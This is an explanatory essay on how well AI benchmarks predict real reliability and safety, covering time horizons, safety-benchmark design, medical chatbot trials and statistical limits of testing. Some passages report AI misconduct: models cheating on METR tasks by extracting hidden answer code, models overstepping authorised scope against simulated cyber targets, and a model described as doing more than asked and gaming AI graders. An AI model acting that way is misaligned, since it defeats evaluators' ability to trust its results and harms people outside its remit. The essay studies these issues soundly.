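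All these curves also assume that a task gets steadily harder for an AI system as it gets longer for a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and re-analyses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs again. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If five-minute tasks are almost as hard for Opus 4.5 as half-hour ones, its success rate on them may be little better than 80%, and every number in the last column of the table is too low.

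The 50% horizon isn't precise either. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, its successor. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show its limit.

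METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Many SWE-bench problems had faulty tests. If 2% of the short tasks did too, an agent that made no mistakes would score 98% on them and have no 99% horizon. We can't tell from the data whether Opus 4.5 can do four-minute tasks with 99% reliability or only seven-second ones.

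### Would it be enough to wait?

Someone who thinks reliability tests are redundant can accept all this and say that the trend matters more than today's number. METR has found very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. Hamilton's results also support this view. As models improved, k hardly changed while the failure rate fell at every stage of a task, and if k is fixed, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor.

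On METR's curve, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 2,600 times its 99% horizon, which is a little over 11 doublings. At four months per doubling, systems would reach 99% reliability on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes nearly four years after they reached 50%. With a constant failure rate, the ratio is only 69, or about six doublings, and the gap is about two years. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape. At 99% reliability, the shop would still get 100 refunds a day wrong.

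For a while, the 50% horizon seemed to be growing much faster than the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Ord thought Opus 4.5 must have a different k, and was puzzled when the estimates indicated that it did not.

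The 80% horizon later rose from 27 minutes to about 4 hours, the figure Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Claude Mythos Preview by early 2026. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is too large to dismiss. The doubling time is also fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

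This is good evidence that errors on tasks like METR's become rarer as capability rises. How useful this evidence is to the shop depends on how closely handling refunds resembles those tasks.

METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and most mistakes can be corrected. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes that very few of them are "punishing". An agent that breaks a program can usually read the error message and try again. If models now finish longer tasks partly because they recover better from mistakes, the gain will be smaller where mistakes can't be undone. For example, an agent that pays a fraudster may be unable to get the money back even if it notices the error a second later.

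METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) addressed some of these differences. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models are weaker where a task needs judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train models on tasks with checkable answers, so we should expect errors to fall fastest on those tasks.

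Success rates also vary widely between tasks inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate without help on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average would mislead anyone planning to use an agent for either job.

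Naam uses such company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says that projections from METR's chart to current models are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to the code. An expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Naam's figures are also rough because he adjusted OpenAI's number himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

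### Safety scores that follow capability

The shop also hopes that a more capable agent will be safer. Safety benchmarks seem to support this, because more capable models often score higher on them.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely capability and safety scores go together across 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning, into one capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. The paper then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on a safety benchmark.

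Models ranked in a similar order on capability and on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Ren and colleagues compare these numbers with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5%, and treat anything below 40% as low.

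That comparison slightly overstates the result. A combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark, so anything related to capability will correlate with it more closely. If the score captures 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at around √0.71, or 84%. MT-Bench's correlation is a little below that, and Chatbot Arena's is well below. Even so, MT-Bench seems to measure mostly what capability benchmarks measure.

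Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, though not all, correlate highly with capability, and they say it is hard to predict which ones will. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no specific safety work, and advertise the higher alignment score as safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing.

The correlation that Ren and colleagues found doesn't show that more capable models are safer, because it is between two test scores and neither one measures harm. People may vote for the friendlier answer, and customers would probably prefer an agent that grants every refund. The models also ranged from ones with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Almost any test would rank the best models above the tiny ones, so the correlation doesn't help the shop choose between two leading models. A low correlation with capability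 doesn't make a safety benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, questions whether capability and safety benchmarks should share a scale. It argues that a capability benchmark describes how well a model does something, while a safety benchmark is a judgment of how much harm the model could cause, which depends on people's values and on how they use the model. GPT-5 writes and reasons far better than GPT-2, but it may also be more dangerous because it could help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce.

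Most of the 210 benchmarks reviewed are poor guides to harm. About 81% test only for known types of risk, with prompts fixed in advance, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest one simple correction, which is to weight a model's failures by how often people make each kind of request:

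calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. The model would therefore fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and a request for sexual content about once in 110, according to the formula. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula.) The correction still doesn't account for severity, and a rare failure over self-harm could be much worse than many failures over sexual content.

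People may also let a more capable system do more. Suppose the shop's first agent makes 500 wrong refunds a day, at $40 each, and a better model cuts the number to 250. Because the new agent makes fewer mistakes, the shop lets it handle furniture as well as clothes. If the average wrong refund is now $200, the daily loss rises from $20,000 to $50,000. The shop could have avoided this by limiting the new agent to clothes, but it would then have given up much of the benefit of a more capable agent.

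### Finishing the job and staying within limits

An agent can also fail by doing its job in a way that nobody authorised. If the shop asks its agent to clear the refund backlog by Friday, the quickest way is to refund everyone, and an agent that did this would pass a test that checked only the backlog.

Cheating complicated METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs. METR adds that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats.

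A benchmark that counts every violation as a failure would tie capability scores more closely to safety, because an agent could score well only by following the rules. The redundancy argument is strongest for such tests. But someone has to think of each rule in advance and detect when an agent breaks it. METR uses automatic searches and several human reviewers to detect cheating, and it can still count only the cheating it finds.

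TNW reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested two OpenAI models in simulations with the company's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed harmful actions that nobody had requested, against simulated targets outside its authorised scope, in 29.2% of runs. That was more than four times the 6.3% rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model.

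Astra may be no more inclined than Sol to ignore its limits, but better able to complete a forbidden action when it attempts one. Suppose both models attempted the forbidden action in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would be almost exactly those that AISI found. This distinction hardly matters to the target's owner, but it is very important for the redundancy argument because the extra capability causes all of the extra harm in this example.

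OpenAI's own test put the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks and probably different harnesses, and AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, which OpenAI may have changed since. So a model may stay within its limits in one kind of situation and overstep them in another. A deployer who saw only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model is safer.

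Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters did not report how often the model overstepped, so outsiders cannot compare it with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, and its decision shows that it did not assume a newer model was safer and that it considered scope separately from capability.

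Other results are more encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke rules less often than older ones on customer-service tasks. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 37.6% on alignment in an evaluation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The previous best score was 9.3%, by Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the new model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data, as a model handling refunds would also need to do.

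It is also far below the 100% that the same model scored on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness. Yet thezvi, a blogger who collects users' reactions to new models, considers the model "pretty misaligned". He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, often does more than it was asked to do, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some users he quotes are delighted with the model. If he is right about the graders, though, tests graded by another model may overstate how well it behaves.

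Evaluators can also separate claims about capability from claims about safety. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to find out how much it might speed up AI research, and states in its summary that it does not attempt to assess the model's alignment. A buyer who read only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that the evaluation covered alignment.

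## Do benchmark scores predict results when people use the system?

An agent that does well on test cases still has to deal with customers, who may forget their order numbers, describe a torn seam as "doesn't fit" or ignore the answer they get. Hardly any of the tests so far involved real customers. τ-bench includes conversations, but a language model plays the customer.

Medicine has the best evidence on how models perform when people use them, but even there it is scarce. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review of studies that evaluated language models for health care. Only 5% of the studies used real patient data, and most asked the models questions about medical knowledge. Computer scientist Deborah Raji tells the magazine that medical exams are the easiest tests to obtain and run. Even studies that use patient data may run the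 model on old hospital records, without anyone acting on its answers.

### A chatbot for worried patients

Some health services hope that chatbots can tell people whether their symptoms need a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

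The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47%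 of the control group did.

Part of the fall from 94.9% may come from the scoring rule, because a longer list of conditions has a better chance of including a correct one. People with a chatbot named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have given longer lists when they worked alone. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote both sets of answers, and it gives no reason to prefer these chatbots to a search engine.

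The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 for taking part, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain. All three models are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could see at what point the right answer was lost. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. So in roughly three out of ten conversations, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, though it would almost certainly have named one if it had been given the full scenario.

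The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask so many questions.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

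Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, many users left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users had to choose among them. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, only a little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Medical training doesn't solve this problem. Bean and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which radiologists using AI and physicians using a language model did worse than the AI alone.

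### Would a better test have predicted this?

The Oxford team also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The team picked the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the scenarios, then compared each model's score with the scores of people who used that model on the matching scenario. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

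For the second test, the team replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models did alone, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their answers varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about two or three points better. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to real people's.

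This is a problem for τ-bench and other benchmarks that simulate customers. A customer returning a purchase may be easier to simulate than a frightened patient, but confirming that would require tests with real customers.

The tests also didn't help much in choosing between the models. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when it worked alone, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversations, and GPT-4o's users named slightly more of them than users of the other models did. Some of these differences could be due to chance, so a health service that picked the model with the top score might have gained nothing.

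### Twelve, nineteen and thirty points

Raman and colleagues used the same study to estimate how much of the fall comes from each difference between the test and real use. They think every benchmark contains hidden assumptions about its users. They distinguish *task assumptions*, which researchers can check against real conversations, from *outcome assumptions*, which depend on what people do afterwards.

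Let R_B be a model's performance on the benchmark, R_D its performance in deployment, and Γₐ the contribution of assumption *a*. Then, approximately,

R_D − R_B = Σₐ Γₐ

Raman and colleagues start from the models' 95% accuracy at naming conditions and drop one assumption at a time. Accuracy falls to 83% when patients write the messages instead of doctors, and falls further to 64% when a conversation replaces the single message. People in the trial got only 34%, and the researchers attribute the remaining 30-point drop to outcome assumptions. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language version for AIhub, attributes all 30 points to the assumption that the model's answer is the final decision, when the patient actually makes that decision.

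Dropping the assumptions in the other order would change the split between 12 and 19 but not the total of 31. The conversations provide a rough check on the total. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of them, so about 26 points were lost before the model gave a right answer and about 35 afterwards. This is close to the even split that Raman and colleagues found.

They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, because no benchmark can measure whether patients follow advice. This seems to understate how much the models contributed to the gap. About two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong, and a benchmark could easily count how many wrong suggestions a user has to sort through. Developers could therefore measure part of the problem behind the last 30 points without a trial, but they would still need one to learn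 how much a fix helped.

The numbers come from a single study, and Raman and colleagues don't expect them to apply everywhere. If a shop's agent pays refunds itself, customers don't have to decide whether to follow its advice, so most of the last 30 points should not arise. But customers still write their own messages and leave out information.

### A card for each benchmark

Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards to make these assumptions explicit. A benchmark's designers answer a short list of factual questions about it once, and anyone considering relying on the benchmark then notes whether each answer holds in their own setting. The table shows their example, slightly shortened, for a chatbot that advises patients.

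| Question | On the benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced physicians | Patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
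| What counts as success? | The model picks the right answer | It depends on what the patient does with the answer |

A card for τ-bench would match the refund shop in most rows. The main exception is the first row, because in τ-bench a language model writes the customers' messages.

A card shows that an assumption fails but not how much the failure matters. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest testing in stages. A team first checks the task assumptions against a small sample of real conversations, then runs user studies only for untested outcome assumptions that look important. They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that a verified assumption allows a simpler evaluation. They may be right, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tried BenchmarkCards in practice, so we don't know whether the cards would help people make better decisions.

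### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult with real patients, whereas the Oxford study used imaginary ones. The tool uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. The clinicians make the final decisions. Most of them are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

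In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers July to September 2024, when clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of consultations. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them and contained made-up or inaccurate content in 3.4%. For instance, the model expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision".

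Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of cases. This was sometimes reasonable, because the reviewers had no safety concerns about 63% of the original notes.

More worryingly, clinicians often seemed to follow bad advice. The reviewers judged some of the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and clinicians seemed to adopt it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, or 58% in total. Good advice had less effect, reducing the risk in only 118 (about a fifth) of the 547 cases where the reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes. (According to the paper's abstract, the tool removed the risk fully in all 118, but the table of results includes partial improvements.) Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm from the advice.

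A harmful suggestion that matched what a clinician already planned to do would appear in the final notes even if the tool had no influence, so its presence there doesn't show that clinicians prefer bad advice. This may have happened often, since inappropriate drugs were the most common problem in both the harmful advice and the original notes. The tool reduced a risk in 118 cases and added one in at most 67.

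Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it runs in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. For diagnostic errors, that is about one fewer visit with an error for every 18 visits.

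Nearly all of these researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. They also had language models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

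### Better notes, similar recoveries

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the second version's effect on patients in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

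These raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra failure per 1,000.

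So a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Only 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure without the tool, so even a perfect tool could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Penda's clinics also have regular audits and peer review, so the tool might help more in a clinic with lower standards. The researchers say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

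Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But the researchers found no difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in children.

Clinicians still often didn't fully follow good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

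Benchmark results might have led Penda to expect a larger effect on patients. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, gave 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses to five language models and 51 Kenyan doctors, most of them in their first year of work. Family physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and the models did better in 9 of 11 areas. The doctors averaged 2.58 out of 5 for not omitting critical information, while the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68. GPT-4o was not one of the five models, so the comparison with the trial is loose. Even so, the models' lead in written answers was much larger than the trial's effect, if any, on whether patients got better.

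Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, saw a similar result when they deployed a language model to support health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. According to Raman and colleagues, the health workers reconsidered their diagnoses and had a higher opinion of the notes written with the model's help, but they became no better at testing the patients who needed it. Their approval was therefore a poor surrogate for better decisions, in the same sense as in the drug trials.

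*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims that benchmark scores mislead in both directions. Many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have produced clinical benefits. The paper recommends that developers use benchmarks only to find promising candidates and justify deployment with prospective studies, which collect results as people use the system.

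A system with a modest score could still be useful. Penda chose GPT-4o even though slower reasoning models are better at difficult medical questions, because clinicians need advice before they have made up their minds. An exam with no time limit doesn't measure speed. The recommendation to use benchmarks to find candidates seems sensible, but the Oxford results suggest that a team should keep several candidates rather than only the top scorer.

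### When the test is too harsh

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. A study in *Nature Health* found that it underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the researchers had made the model pick a multiple-choice answer after a single message, so it could not ask questions. The worrying cases came from only two scenarios, with about 85% from one. When OpenAI let the model respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of those cases. Researchers at Macquarie University soon agreed that the 52% figure depended heavily on the test's format.

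OpenAI has an interest in the result. Also, a question from the model is not yet a correct answer, and it doesn't help if the patient replies "no, nothing else" and goes to bed. In the Oxford study, users often went the whole conversation without mentioning some of their symptoms. The single-message test probably exaggerated the danger, but OpenAI's retest doesn't measure how many people with an emergency would get to hospital.

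### Is code different?

Raman and colleagues exempt programming from their argument. They consider coding tests representative of deployment because developers can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment much like the one where people will use it. This reasoning has some merit, since a program that sorts a list correctly in a test will also sort it correctly for a customer, whether or not the customer trusts it.

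But software work passes through people too. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept. They may turn down a fix that passes every test because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or changes something that nobody asked about. They may also want a fix that fails a badly written test, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many such tests. Let p be the share of fixes that pass, a the share of passing fixes that maintainers would accept, and b the share of failing fixes that they would accept. Then

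share accepted = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose 80% of an agent's fixes pass the benchmark's tests, and maintainers would accept 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The benchmark score is 80%, but maintainers would accept only 52% of the fixes. A company can estimate both acceptance rates for its own projects by asking its maintainers to review a sample of fixes without showing them the test results.

The pass rate can still show which of two agents is better if a and b are about the same for both. They are less likely to be similar if one developer has trained its model much harder to pass tests, which don't measure whether code is readable.

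### When scores carry over

In these studies, tests and field results agree best on the quality of the model's own advice. On the Kenyan nurses' cases, physicians gave the models between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for following medical guidelines. In Penda's clinics, reviewers found that GPT-4o's advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time. The test scores did not predict the clinic result, since the models differed and the clinic records are older than the test. Still, it makes sense that the results agree, because both concerned primary care in Kenya, trained staff described the patients, and physicians judged the written advice whether or not anyone acted on it.

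The gap also seems smaller when a model works from records instead of talking to patients. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Hager and colleagues (2024) in which models that had done well on licensing exams had to diagnose patients from real hospital data. The models' performance fell by up to 15%, far less than the 61 points in the Oxford study, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

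A benchmark is therefore more likely to predict how well a refund agent performs if the agent reads a completed form and issues the payment itself than if it chats with customers and advises a clerk. But without a clerk, every bad decision the agent makes takes effect. Penda's clinicians didn't use a lot of the good advice they received, but they also kept 42% of the harmful advice out of their notes.

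### Which part needs repair?

The right remedy depends on where the failure occurred. A developer can locate it by checking whether the model answers correctly when given all the facts, whether the right answer comes up in real conversations, and whether users act on it. In the Oxford study, the success rate for naming conditions was about 95% at the first step, 69% at the second, and 34% at the third.

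Even with all the facts, the model was wrong on nearly half of the choices between self-care, a doctor and an ambulance. To fix such errors, the developer needs a better model or better training. Contradictory advice on nearly identical messages is also a failure of the model. These are the failures that a benchmark is most likely to reveal.

A higher exam score doesn't show that a model asks users enough questions or presents its suggestions clearly. When a model gets a case wrong only because it never learned about an important symptom, it should ask more questions. When it names the right condition among several wrong ones, it could offer fewer suggestions or say plainly which one needs urgent attention.

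Other failures come from the way people work, and Penda's fixes for them would not have raised GPT-4o's score on a medical exam. Penda first considered having AI Consult check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back, so the tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on from it. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could set off another before the clinician had finished writing, and too many alerts made clinicians ignore them. Penda changed what triggered an alert and how serious a problem had to be. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had a larger effect after Penda also began actively encouraging clinicians to use it.

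The refund shop could sort its failures in the same way. Suppose it reruns 100 refund cases that ended badly, this time giving the agent complete information. The agent still gets 30 wrong. It gets another 50 right once it has the order number or the reason for the return, so the shop should ask for these on its form. In the last 20, the agent was right the first time, but a clerk overruled it. A model with a higher benchmark score might get some of the first 30 right.

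## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

Suppose the shop repairs the failures it knows about, and its refund agent then gets all 500 requests in a test right. The agent might still fail on 1 in 1,000 requests, because an agent with that failure rate has a 61% chance of getting through 500 without a failure.

To see what a clean result does rule out, let p be the chance that the agent fails on a request. If the requests are independent trials, the chance of no failures in n of them is

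P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. At the borderline, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 500 requests without a failure, that limit is about 0.6%, so a shop that handles 10,000 requests a day could still get about 60 of them wrong.

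To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests, or once a day, the shop needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000, and if two fail, about 63,000. The shop also has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose it plans to stop at 30,000 if it sees no failures and to continue to 47,000 if it sees one. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 then gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

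The limit is the highest rate that fits the result, and the true rate may be much lower. Drug companies have the same problem with side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators want companies to use the rule of three, and that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of harmful requests that testers use to check whether a model refuses. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests, the rule puts its rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. For 2,100 requests, the largest set the paper reviews, the limit is 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would still get a clean result on the 520-request set 59.4% of the time. Sets of this size can rule out a rate of 1%, but popular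 chatbots answer so many requests that ruling out 1% is not reassuring.

### A million years of testing

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

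Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

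A refund agent is easier to test because the shop can run many saved requests at once. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. For that system, 16 days of testing would be enough. But they add that somebody must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If clerks charge $5 per request, checking 30,000 decisions would cost the shop $150,000.

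Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to keep working after a clean test. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, they calculate that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only an even chance of running for that many more without failing. If we count requests instead of hours, an agent that has handled 30,000 requests without failing has a 75% chance of handling the next day's 10,000 without failing.

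Engineers usually know something before testing, such as how the developer's earlier products turned out, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might hope. If we started with no opinion about the developer and all n earlier products met the requirement, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and only if the new product resembles the old ones. An engineer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed it already.

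### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. At the time, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For each kind of event, the table shows how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

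| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

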